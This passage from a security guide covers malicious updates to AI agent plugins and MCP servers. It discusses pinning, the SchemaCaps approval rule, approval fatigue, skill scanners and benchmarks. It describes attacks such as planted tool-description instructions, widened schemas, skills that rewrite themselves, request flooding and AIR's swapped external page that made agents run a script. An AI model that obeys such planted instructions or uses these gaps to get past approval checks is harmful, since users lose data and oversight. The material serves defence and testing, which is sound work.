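A pin blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. If the approved version of Expenses has a flaw that exposes employees' bank details, every pinned machine keeps that flaw until someone approves the repaired version. Pinning the client itself carries the same risk. For Plugin4Shell, updating is the only complete fix where one exists, according to Help Net Security, so an organisation that had frozen Claude Code at an earlier version would have remained exposed.

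This is a serious objection to pins that nobody maintains. An old plugin with a publicly known flaw may well be a greater risk than a new release that might be malicious. The usual answer is to keep the pin but make it quick to update to a new version, which takes some organisation.

Most teams would start with a review queue, where the client keeps using the approved version while a reviewer examines the new one. DataStax's *MCP trust* describes a project that keeps its tool hashes in a lock file next to its source code. If a tool definition changes, an automatic check fails, and a developer who intended the change updates the lock file. A colleague can then see exactly which definitions changed during ordinary code review.

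trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* suggests a way to sort the queue. Changes that come with a new version number go to routine re-approval, while a changed description under an old number alerts the security team at once. The second half of the rule is sound, since honest publishers rarely have a reason to do that. The first half shouldn't reassure anyone, because an attacker can raise a version number too. The harmful release of postmark-mcp had a new number of its own.

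Staged rollout limits the damage when a reviewer approves the wrong release. If only ten agents had received Meetings 1.1 on the first day, at most ten could have loaded it before staff removed it, compared with 150 in the earlier example. However, those ten must use the plugin for real work, or the harm will not appear until the next stage. An attacker can also delay the harmful behaviour until the rollout is complete.

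A waiting period relies on other people to find the problem first. In the cases described earlier, a three-day wait would have stopped only the malicious PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign. A two-week wait would have stopped postmark-mcp as well, but not the harmful Paperclip skills. These cases are few and were all detected, so they can't establish a safe waiting period. If a plugin has few users, waiting may achieve nothing because nobody else is checking it.

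A long waiting period also delays security fixes, so the organisation needs an emergency route. It can let an urgent fix skip the wait but should still review it, pin the new version and roll it out to a small group first. If even that takes too long, the administrator can disable the affected tool in the meantime. An attacker could describe a harmful release as an urgent fix, so the organisation should require confirmation from a source other than the publisher, such as an independent advisory or a reviewer who can see that the new code closes a real flaw.

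In a simulation, the team can release a harmless repair for a flaw it planted in its own test plugin and, separately, a marked "malicious" version, both labelled urgent. It then measures how long the repair takes to reach every machine and checks whether anyone approves the "malicious" version because of its label.

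## Deciding which updates need a new approval

A client that pins a plugin can hold back every new version until someone approves it. Shen and colleagues recommend this policy, but it works only if reviewers can keep up. That depends on how often plugins change and how many of the changes deserve attention.

### How often MCP servers change

For *Same Name, Different Server*, published in September 2026, Obada Kraishan collected every entry in the public MCP registry. It listed 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of them had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the one before it:

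- 51.1% of the 8,900 servers had changed the description, packages or remote addresses they advertise.
- 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same but its description or destination did not.
- 4.2% (370 servers) had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping their registry name.

The label "silent" sounds worse than it is because it covers any reworded description, even a corrected spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers in the silent group had reworded a description.

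The moved endpoints are more relevant to security. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves were malicious and expects most were routine migrations. But a user who has already installed the server can't tell a migration from a takeover, because in both cases the name stays the same, the data goes to another machine and the protocol sends no notice. Kraishan therefore recommends asking for consent again whenever the host changes. That would cause few interruptions, since there were 441 such moves among the 37,160 version changes in the census, or about one in 84.

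Because the registry doesn't record tool definitions, these figures don't measure how often the tools themselves change. They also cover only servers with several versions. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed what they advertise.

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for weaknesses. Among the 6,699 scanned servers with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Their probability of having one was higher by a smaller factor. For example, if 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of those with a silent change would have one, which is 2.5 times the share.

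The ratio also does not show that silent changes are attacks or that they make servers less safe. Most of the high-severity findings concerned servers that were open to the network without proper authentication, which suggests carelessness more than hostility. The scanner detected no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers it covered, and when Kraishan checked a sample of its findings by hand, only 56% were correct. The comparison also does not adjust for a server's age or size, although Kraishan found more weaknesses in older and larger servers, and older servers have had more time to change. Kraishan suggests that frequent changes and weak code both come from poor development practices. A silent change is therefore a reason to review a server sooner, but it is weak evidence that a particular update is harmful.

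### Compatible updates and updates that widen authority

Software developers call an update compatible if everything that worked before still works. For a tool, this means the new input schema accepts every call the old one accepted. Compatibility keeps programs from breaking, but a security team can't use it to tell whether the update lets the agent do more than the user approved.

Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer, provides a real example. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument named `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but the same text can have different effects in different shells. An organisation's rule for blocking dangerous commands in one shell might therefore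 no longer work once the agent could choose another.

Desktop Commander's release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, disclose this change and present it as a convenience for Windows users who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt. The same release also began blocking some dangerous commands by default, so it tightened the tool's security while widening the agent's authority.

Some possible changes to the `submit_claim` tool in the Expenses plugin show that the two properties are independent. The table assumes that the tool rejects arguments its schema doesn't list.

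| Change to `submit_claim` | Do old calls still work? | Can the agent do more? |
|---|---|---|
| New optional argument for a second recipient | Yes | Yes |
| New compulsory argument for a second recipient | No | Yes |
| Currency limited to euros, where any currency was allowed before | No | No |
| Reworded description | Yes | Not through the schema |

### The SchemaCaps rule

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a rule that keeps an existing approval unless an update widens the agent's authority. It calls an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. The `shell` argument is authority-bearing, but a limit on the number of search results is not.

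The rule compares effective values. An argument's effective value is the value supplied in the call or, if the call omits the argument, the default stated in the schema. If the argument is omitted and has no default, its effective value is ⊥, meaning the server decides.

Let *S* be the approved schema, *S′* the new one, and [*S*] the set of calls that *S* accepts. An update is compatible if

[*S*] ⊆ [*S′*]

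or, in words, if the new schema accepts everything the old one did. Now let *K* be the authority-bearing arguments, together with any extra fields that the schema accepts without listing them. π_K[*S*] is the set of all combinations of effective values that these arguments can have in calls that *S* accepts. The update is non-amplifying if

π_K[*S′*] ⊆ π_K[*S*]

Non-amplification requires that every combination the agent can send under the new schema was already possible under the approved one. This is stricter than compatibility about additions, since a compatible schema must accept everything the old one did but may also accept more.

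In Desktop Commander 0.1.34, the agent couldn't supply a value for `shell`, so the only effective value was ⊥ (no value). In 0.1.35, the effective value could be ⊥ or any text. Because this set of possible values is larger, the update amplifies the agent's authority and needs a new approval.

The client applies the rule to each changed tool as follows.

1. **Check the server's identity.** If the command that launches the server or the name it reports has changed, the client suspends the tool.
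2. **Check the organisation's labels.** An organisation can label arguments as authority-bearing or inert. If someone has relabelled a previously approved argument as inert, the client suspends the tool.
3. **Check the server's hints.** The client suspends a tool that the server no longer marks as read-only, or newly marks as destructive or able to reach outside systems.
4. **Compare the schemas.** If they are identical, the approval stands, even if the description or title has changed.
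5. **Look for linked arguments.** Suppose the old schema required either a project's number or its path, and the new one requires neither. A call could already omit either argument, but not both. Checking them separately would miss this, so the client suspends any tool whose approved schema links arguments in this way. It does the same if it can't resolve a reference in the schema.
6. **Check every argument not labelled inert.** The client suspends the tool if an argument accepts new values, becomes optional or has a new default. It also does so if the schema adds an argument to a list that was closed, or starts to accept unlisted ones.
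7. **Keep the approval.** If the tool passes every check, the client ties the approval to the new schema and adds a signed entry to its log.

A suspended tool disappears from the model's list, and the client blocks calls to it. The user can then approve the new version, approve it with tighter limits or reject it.

By default, the client has no labels and treats every argument as authority-bearing. This causes more approval requests, but an attacker can't avoid them by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name.

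The rule also guards against one form of gradual change, because it has no threshold that a series of small releases could stay under. If each version of Expenses from 1.1 to 1.3 allows only values that the previous version allowed, then 1.3 allows nothing that 1.0 did not. Ameur and colleagues verified this argument with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The proof assumes that the client compares each pair of schemas correctly, but no program can do so for every possible schema. Ameur and colleagues tested their rule on 600 generated changes with known answers. An earlier version silently accepted 27 of the 330 changes that widened authority. The corrected version accepted none of these and none of the 333 in a second set, but it required approval for 123 of the 270 harmless changes in the first set (46%). The researchers built the generator themselves, and it omitted some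 features of real schemas. They disclose that Claude helped write the code and drafted most of the paper, and they have released the code and data so others can check the results.

This definition leaves a gap. In JSON Schema, the language of input schemas, a tool accepts unlisted arguments unless its schema forbids them. If the approved schema of `create_event` doesn't forbid them, a forwarding address was technically always allowed, and SchemaCaps will accept Meetings 1.1 without a new approval. Listing the address still matters, because a model has little reason to supply an argument it hasn't been told about. An attacker could exploit the gap by publishing a permissive schema in version 1.0. A client could close it by rejecting arguments that the approved schema doesn't list, although this would break tools that rely on them.

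### A staged test of four rules

Ameur and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones. The first accepts all updates without requiring new approval, the second pins the approved version and requires approval for any change, and the third checks compatibility and requires approval only if some old calls would fail. The test used a reporting server with two tools, one that sent reports to a team address and one that deployed software only to a test environment. A message in the server's inbox contained an instruction to forward reports to an outside address.

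For each change, the researchers approved the original tool, released the update and recorded whether the harmful call succeeded. In the table, "without labels" means the default version of SchemaCaps. "With labels" means the organisation had marked three harmless arguments, including `priority`, as inert.

| Change | Accept all | Pin | Compatibility | SchemaCaps without labels | SchemaCaps with labels |
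|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports can go to a copy address | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A field enters in two steps, after the tool starts to accept unlisted fields | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent uses an unlisted field after the tool starts to accept them | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
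| The deployment tool accepts more environments | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Harmless change involving `priority` | No request | Approval request | No request | Approval request | No request |
| The server behaves differently under the same schema | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

As the last row shows, an update like the one to postmark-mcp would pass every rule if the definition stayed the same.

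A scripted planner made the calls and always obeyed the planted instruction, so the results show how the client behaves, not how often a real model would use the new copy address. The test also stopped at the approval request, so a "blocked" attack could still succeed if an administrator later approved the wider tool without reading the request.

Using argument names to guess which arguments carry authority was less reliable than either version in the table. This method missed the wider choice of deployment environments because the argument's name, `env`, matched none of its patterns.

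Ameur and colleagues also replayed six real updates that they had already identified as widening. These updates included the Desktop Commander change, a new address where the web-scraping server Firecrawl could send results, and a new target project in a GitLab tool. The pin and SchemaCaps suspended all six tools, and the compatibility rule suspended none. The researchers compared only the tool lists and did not run the servers.

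### How many approvals each rule requires

To measure the burden of each rule, the researchers installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The sample included the official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones. The tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times, and 580 of these changes were compatible. Of those, 412 widened at least one argument or let the tool accept new unlisted arguments.

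| Rule | New approvals for existing tools | What passes without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | The above, and edits to descriptions and titles |
| SchemaCaps without labels | 645 | The above, and schema changes that it judges non-amplifying |
| Compatibility | 617 | All 580 compatible schema changes, including the 412 that widened something |
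| SchemaCaps with labels guessed from names | 413 | Everything the default version lets through, and widened arguments whose names look harmless |

SchemaCaps required only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but for very different changes. At least 333 of the compatibility rule's 617 approval requests were for tools that had become strictly narrower, for example by no longer accepting some values. These requests help a developer find broken calls, but they don't show that a tool has gained new authority.

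The choice between a full pin and SchemaCaps depends largely on how to handle edits to descriptions. A full pin required 807 approvals for edits to descriptions and titles alone, while SchemaCaps required none. But the harmful sentence in Expenses 1.1 was such an edit, and SchemaCaps would keep the old approval for that version. An organisation that adopts SchemaCaps therefore needs another check on descriptions. An attacker can also change the server's code and narrow the schema in the same release. A full pin would at least prompt a review of that release, but SchemaCaps would not.

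SchemaCaps requires 68% fewer approvals than a full pin for existing tools, but 47% fewer when added tools are included (1,552 instead of 2,911). The reduction is smaller because every rule requires approval for a new tool, and the sampled releases added 907.

Most of the remaining requests are still about minor changes. People reviewed a selection of the changed arguments and confirmed at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an authority-bearing argument. These account for about one request in 26 under a full pin and about one in eight under SchemaCaps, so a reviewer using SchemaCaps is more likely to be looking at an important change. None of the 76 is necessarily malicious, and the earlier calculation that attacks make up a small share of alarms still applies.

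These figures can't predict the workload in another organisation. The researchers examined at most 20 releases of each server, and two servers accounted for 62 of the 84 important changes that the name-based method flagged. The official servers had none. One of the two, which automates mobile devices, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. A client could combine such edits into one approval request per release, but a reviewer who saw 37 similar entries could easily overlook one that differed.

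An agent's authority can also grow outside its tools' schemas, for example when an administrator gives it a broader credential or removes a confirmation step. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) record such settings in a structured file and use a program to compare versions of the file. The program identified all 33 changes they introduced, a modest result because each change was to a field it compares. Still, a reviewer could use the file to notice changes that SchemaCaps ignores.

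### What current clients do when a tool widens

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products. They ran four against a test server, read the source code of one and relied on documentation for three. During a session, the server changed a file-reading tool by removing a restriction on which files the tool could read and adding a web address to which it could send data. The server kept the tool's name and description the same, then announced the change.

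| Product | Evidence | Response to a widened schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Test and source code | Sends the wider call without comparing definitions |
| MCP Python SDK | Test and source code | Sends the wider call |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which is tied to the tool's name |
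| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the tool list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |

Neither observation nor documentation showed any of the eight products asking for a new approval when a tool's scope widened. This evidence is limited. Three of the products are SDKs, which developers use to build clients, and a developer can add an approval step that the SDK lacks. For Claude Code, the documentation may not match the program's behaviour. The researchers also found that mcp-scan's pinning feature disappeared in version 0.4.6.

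ChatGPT, which the survey did not include, by contrast keeps a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools, according to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A widened schema so has no effect until an administrator refreshes the app and publishes it again. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* confirms that administrators refresh the tool list themselves. According to the forum reply, nobody notifies them that an app needs a review, so users may get errors from an outdated definition.

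The snapshot doesn't cover the code that runs. Another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, explains that calls still go to the publisher's live server.

### Approval fatigue

Requesting approval for every risky update helps only if someone reads the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

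Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

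Anthropic published these results to promote a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They were also judging commands in the middle of a task, not plugin updates. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' conditions stayed the same throughout.

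In practice, users do not always review what they approve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

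Many users respond to fatigue by choosing "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this choice silently widens what the user trusts. The choice is especially risky in a client that ties approvals to a tool's name. If a user always allows `read_file` when it can read only one folder, that approval also covers a later version that reads the whole disk and sends files to a web address.

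*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely, and concluded that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The paper assumed how strong this fatigue is, so its simulation can't show how many prompts are too many. It does illustrate the weakness of the compatibility rule, which triggers slightly fewer requests than SchemaCaps but for the wrong changes.

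The same study simulated an attacker who floods the user with requests. The attack always succeeded against one type of simulated user when nothing limited the number of requests, and in roughly half of the trials when limits applied. A hostile publisher could try something similar by releasing many trivial updates before the harmful one. A full pin is the easiest rule to exploit this way because any edit to a description triggers a request.

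Even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands, so a better rule for when to ask can't make a hurried user a reliable reviewer. It makes more sense to send plugin updates to an administrator, who reviews them outside the task and sees the old and new definitions side by side, with a sentence explaining what the change does. For Meetings 1.1, that sentence could be "This tool can now email calendar entries to an address the agent chooses." Anthropic's usage data offers some support for this approach. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted a different result, not because they had spotted a danger.

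### What browser extensions show

Browsers have faced the same decision for years, because extensions also update automatically. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Firefox keeps the old version unless the user accepts the new permissions, according to Mozilla's *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020). Both browsers install other updates without a new approval, so users only have to approve increases in an extension's authority.

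Browsers' permission rules for extensions are stronger than SchemaCaps in one respect, because a browser can prevent an extension without camera permission from using the camera. An input schema limits only what the agent sends to the server, so a local MCP server can do things that are not described in its schema.

Even an honest developer can lose many users by asking for a new permission. *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes how Maddock needed to let a website open two pop-up windows. The only suitable permission also covered the camera, microphone and location. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to accept the permission, and 50,000 of them left within days, compared with about 700 on a normal day. Maddock thinks many had already stopped using the extension. He withdrew the permission and made it optional, so that the extension would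 request it only when needed.

Mozilla made a similar change after finding that repeated prompts could overwhelm users and that some were stuck on old versions. Developers can now ask for certain permissions when a feature first needs them, instead of during an update. An MCP client could similarly let the agent use `create_event` as before and ask for approval only when a call includes a forwarding address. The request would arrive during a task, when users are least careful, but most users would never see it.

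Firefox has also asked users for approval when an extension gained no new access. In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, Palant (2017) describes reducing an extension's access from all websites to 193 Google domains. Firefox presented the shorter list as new permissions, and users complained. In *Extensions shouldn't prompt for new permissions that are included in existing permissions*, bennettcyphers reported the same fault when Privacy Badger, which already had access to every site, listed twitter.com separately. Firefox would have avoided both prompts by comparing the new set of sites with the old one, as SchemaCaps does for arguments.

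Attackers can get around a new-permission rule by requesting broad permissions at the start. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes a fake Google Authenticator extension that asked for far more access than it needed and contained unused code. The security company concluded that the developer could later add a harmful update without requesting further permissions. A tool whose first schema accepts any argument gives an MCP publisher the same advantage. The rule therefore depends on a strict first review, and an administrator should refuse a schema that is broader than the tool's purpose.

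### Testing the approval rule

A red team can release five versions of Meetings, each as a separate update to the same baseline, to find out which rule a client follows. The baseline schema should forbid unlisted arguments, except in the test of a permissive schema.

| Update to Meetings | Full pin | Compatibility | SchemaCaps without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a forwarding address | Request | No request | Request |
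| Adds the same address to a permissive schema | Request | No request | No request |
| Adds a harmless marker sentence to the description | Request | No request | No request |
| Shortens the list of permitted meeting lengths | Request | Request | No request |
| Adds a harmless marker to the server's answer | No request | No request | No request |

Before releasing each version, the team should select "always allow" for `create_event` on some machines, since many users will have done so. If the forwarding address goes through without an approval prompt on those machines but triggers one on the others, the saved permission has overridden the approval rule.

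Testing the reviewers takes longer. The team can mix one marked update into several weeks of ordinary ones and record how many requests each administrator had already handled, whether they opened the comparison, and what they decided. One approval in one exercise is weak evidence of how often that administrator misses harmful updates. With enough volunteers, the team can give everyone the same updates but show half of them the raw definitions and the other half a plain sentence about the new authority, then compare how many in each group refuse the marked update.

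## Scanning new versions and relying on the model to refuse

People who handle many approval requests miss dangerous ones, so organisations often use a scanner to check each new version of a plugin for anything suspicious before a person reviews it. Some organisations also rely on the agent's own model to refuse harmful instructions. Either can stop some malicious updates, but most scanners read only the files the publisher ships, and the model often reads only the plugin's text.

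### What a scanner examines

Scanners rely on four methods, and many products combine several of them.

The simplest method is to look for known patterns, such as the fingerprint of a virus, the address of a criminal's server or a command that deletes files. VirusTotal, a Google service, collects the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines and address-reputation services. Pattern matching is fast and cheap, but it can't detect an attack that nobody has listed.

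Other scanners analyse the structure of the code. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study of six scanners for agent skills, Cisco's free skill-scanner follows data through shell and Python programs and looks for suspicious combinations of actions across files. In Meetings 1.1, such a tool might show that calendar entries now reach a function that sends email, but it can't determine whether the organisation wants this.

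A language model can judge whether a plugin's behaviour fits its stated purpose, and it can read instructions as well as code. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a model in three stages, which gather context, look for problems and then review the findings. The result depends heavily on the model. On one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 but 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are real.)

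In a trial run, the scanner installs the plugin in a sandbox, gives the agent a task and records what happens. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a trial of a public skill advertised as checking for and applying updates. When the researchers used it for this, it also downloaded files from unverified servers, tried to install Python packages for the whole system and started an unrelated skill. However, a trial run shows only the behaviour that the chosen task triggers. A plugin that waits a week before acting, or acts only on invoices, may do nothing unusual in the sandbox.

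A product's errors depend partly on how it combines these methods. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity, but can't remove anything the fixed rules found. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a model reviews all findings and keeps only those it confirms. This should reduce false alarms, but the model can discard a correct finding. Yang, Ying and colleagues found scanners that had detected a threat and then classified it as harmless or out of scope.

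### Comparing the new version with the approved one

A scanner given only the new version has to assess the whole plugin, and legitimate plugins do many risky things. When Yang, Ying and colleagues collected scan reports for about 84,500 skills on ClawHub, SkillSpector reported at least one finding for 91.4% of them and advised against installing 45.8%. Scanning a new version will therefore usually produce findings, most of which may apply equally to the version already in use.

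Comparing the scan results for two versions removes the findings that the organisation has already accepted. Suppose a scanner reports six findings for Meetings 1.0, such as that the plugin reads a calendar and uses an account. For Meetings 1.1, it reports the same six and a seventh, that the plugin sends calendar entries to a new address. The reviewer needs to consider only the seventh.

The approved version also shows what the plugin needs to work. In an email tool, a line of code that adds a recipient is unremarkable. But a reviewer who learns that this line is the only change since the last version of postmark-mcp will want to know why every email now needs another recipient. If a scanner's language model receives both versions and the release notes, it can also answer the narrower question of whether the announced change requires the new behaviour.

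The comparison, like pinning a version, depends on a careful first review. Legitimate rewrites also trigger alarms, as the 37% false-alarm rate in *Agent Skill Security* showed. A scanner that uses a language model may also report different findings for identical files. The team can measure this variation by scanning the approved version several times before scanning the update.

Comparing files only when an update arrives misses any changes a skill later makes to itself. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which a script alters the stored skill during a first task that finishes normally, and the harm occurs when a later task uses the skill again. These attacks succeeded in up to 69.3% of cases, depending on the agent. A defender can look for them by comparing the installed files with the approved copy after each session.

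Such a check should cause few false alarms. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) searched 15,067 skills that contain code for instructions telling the agent to modify that code. An automatic filter left 133 candidates, and after reviewing them manually, the researchers concluded that legitimate skills very rarely change their own code.

### How scanners perform on MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of skill scanners. The researchers collected 703 malicious skills from public repositories, generated 3,214 more and added 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. For comparison, they treated 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub as benign.

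A language model made the generated skills by inserting known attacks into copies of ordinary skills. An agent then ran each result in a sandbox, and the researchers kept it only if the intended behaviour appeared or, for attacks written as instructions, if the agent recognised and refused them. These runs confirmed 94.5% of the candidates with harmful code but only 75.8% of those with harmful instructions. Some of the unconfirmed candidates were probably faulty attacks, but the difference suggests that a trial run is less likely to expose harmful instructions than harmful code.

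The table gives the results for eight of the twelve scanner configurations. The last column is the number of false alarms divided by 4,000.

| Scanner | Main method | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco skill-scanner, with model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
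| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco skill-scanner, without model | Rules and code structure | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

The scanners that use a language model catch far more, but they also flag many benign skills that install software or ask for passwords. If 1 update in 1,000 were malicious, only about 1 in 240 of Sentry's alarms would be real. Skill Security Scan flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones, so in this collection a skill it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it didn't.

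Scanners detected malicious instructions less reliably than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks that used harmful code and 74.8% of those that used only instructions. Without its language model, Cisco's scanner caught 46.9% and 18.7% respectively. A team testing its scanner on updates should therefore test changes to a skill's text and changes to its scripts separately.

The ranking is very different on the 703 skills from public repositories alone. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of them, compared with 21.6% of the whole collection. Snyk Agent Scan's detection rate rose from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. These figures alone don't show that VirusTotal is excellent against real attacks and weak only against artificial ones.

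The 703 skills are too alike to support that conclusion. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 609 tried to deliver malware, usually disguised as software the skill needed. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609 but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials directly. Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from the same collection, which left 193 skills, and judged 148 of these clearly malicious.

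Timing probably helped VirusTotal as well. Guo, Jia and colleagues found the skills starting from public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies had already had time to add the malware to their lists. A malicious update is most dangerous in its first hours, before anyone has reported it, and the 87.9% is weak evidence of how many VirusTotal would catch then.

VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate may also make it look better than it is. The 4,000 benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal flagged were probably less likely to be in the sample.

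Yang, Ying and colleagues used a smaller dataset of 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, but they removed duplicates and checked the labels of real skills by hand. The best scanner overall was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review. With Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. No public registry in the study used it. The best scanner that a registry used was Cisco's, which missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones. Scanners would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers left out skills whose intent was unclear and benign skills with risky behaviour.

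The researchers also found that many of the scanners' false alarms came from flagging a sensitive action, such as reading a credential, without checking whether the skill needed it. Others came from mistaking a security weakness for malice, or from flagging a keyword that had an innocent meaning. Many misses occurred because a scanner detected the harmful behaviour but rated it as too minor to block the skill. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors, its average F1 score improved in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

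Older security tools don't reliably separate malicious skills from benign ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues tested five scanners made for software packages and six defences against planted instructions. OSSGadget, a package scanner from Microsoft, caught 97.3% of malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 benign ones. GuardDog, from Datadog, flagged only 49 benign skills but caught only 15.4% of the malicious ones. Attention Tracker, a defence against planted instructions, flagged every skill in the collection.

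Both studies give each scanner only one version of a skill, with no approved earlier version to compare it with, so the results measure how well scanners judge new plugins rather than updates. Comparing versions might improve the results, but nobody has measured the effect on these collections.

### How far scanners disagree

An organisation might hope to reduce errors by running several scanners and acting when they agree. The results in *ClawHub Security Signals* suggest that agreement is too rare for this. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a set of fixed code and text rules, and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills:

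- SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the fixed rules 6.6%.
- At least one of the three flagged 35,600 skills (52.8%).
- Only one scanner flagged 81.9% of those 35,600.
- All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner in any pair, at most 10.4% were flagged by both, which is only slightly more overlap than chance would produce. A rule that blocked updates flagged by all three scanners would therefore rarely block anything, while a rule that blocked updates flagged by any one of them would stop more than half of all skills.

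Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners looking for different things. VirusTotal searches files for known malware, while SkillSpector considers how much access a skill has and whether it explains what it does. One skill in the collection copies meeting notes to the user's computer using an existing login. SkillSpector gave it the highest risk score, 100, but ClawHub classed it as clean because it openly describes what it does. Both assessments are reasonable, since the skill has sensitive access and uses it as advertised.

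ClawHub's final verdicts show the same division. Of the 206 skills it classed as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 it classed as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%.

These percentages are not detection rates, because the verdicts came from a language model, usually GPT-5.5, that had read the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues warn against treating its verdicts as the truth. For 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the model relied on other information, such as the skill's origin. Several of the researchers also work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, or for the foundation behind ClawHub. The scanners' disagreement is more reliable, because measuring it does not require knowing which scanner was right.

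For a simulated update, the team should record each scanner's result separately and note whether that scanner examines the part that changed. If Meetings 1.1 changes only a skill's wording, VirusTotal is expected to flag nothing, and an alert from SkillSpector is informative only if it didn't also appear for Meetings 1.0.

### AIR's test on a public marketplace

All of these scanners can miss a change that happens outside the files. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this with a live simulation, using a harmless skill that claimed to build web pages. According to The Hacker News, it ran as follows:

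1. AIR submitted the skill to a public marketplace with 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill's files contained nothing harmful but referred the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled.
2. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the registry skills.sh, classed the skill as safe.
3. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
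4. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the outside page. The new page directed the agent to download and run a script.
5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used the addresses to count the agents it had reached, and reported about 26,000, some of them on corporate accounts.

This was in effect a malicious update without a new version, so pinning the package would not have caught it, and rescanning the same files would have given the same result.

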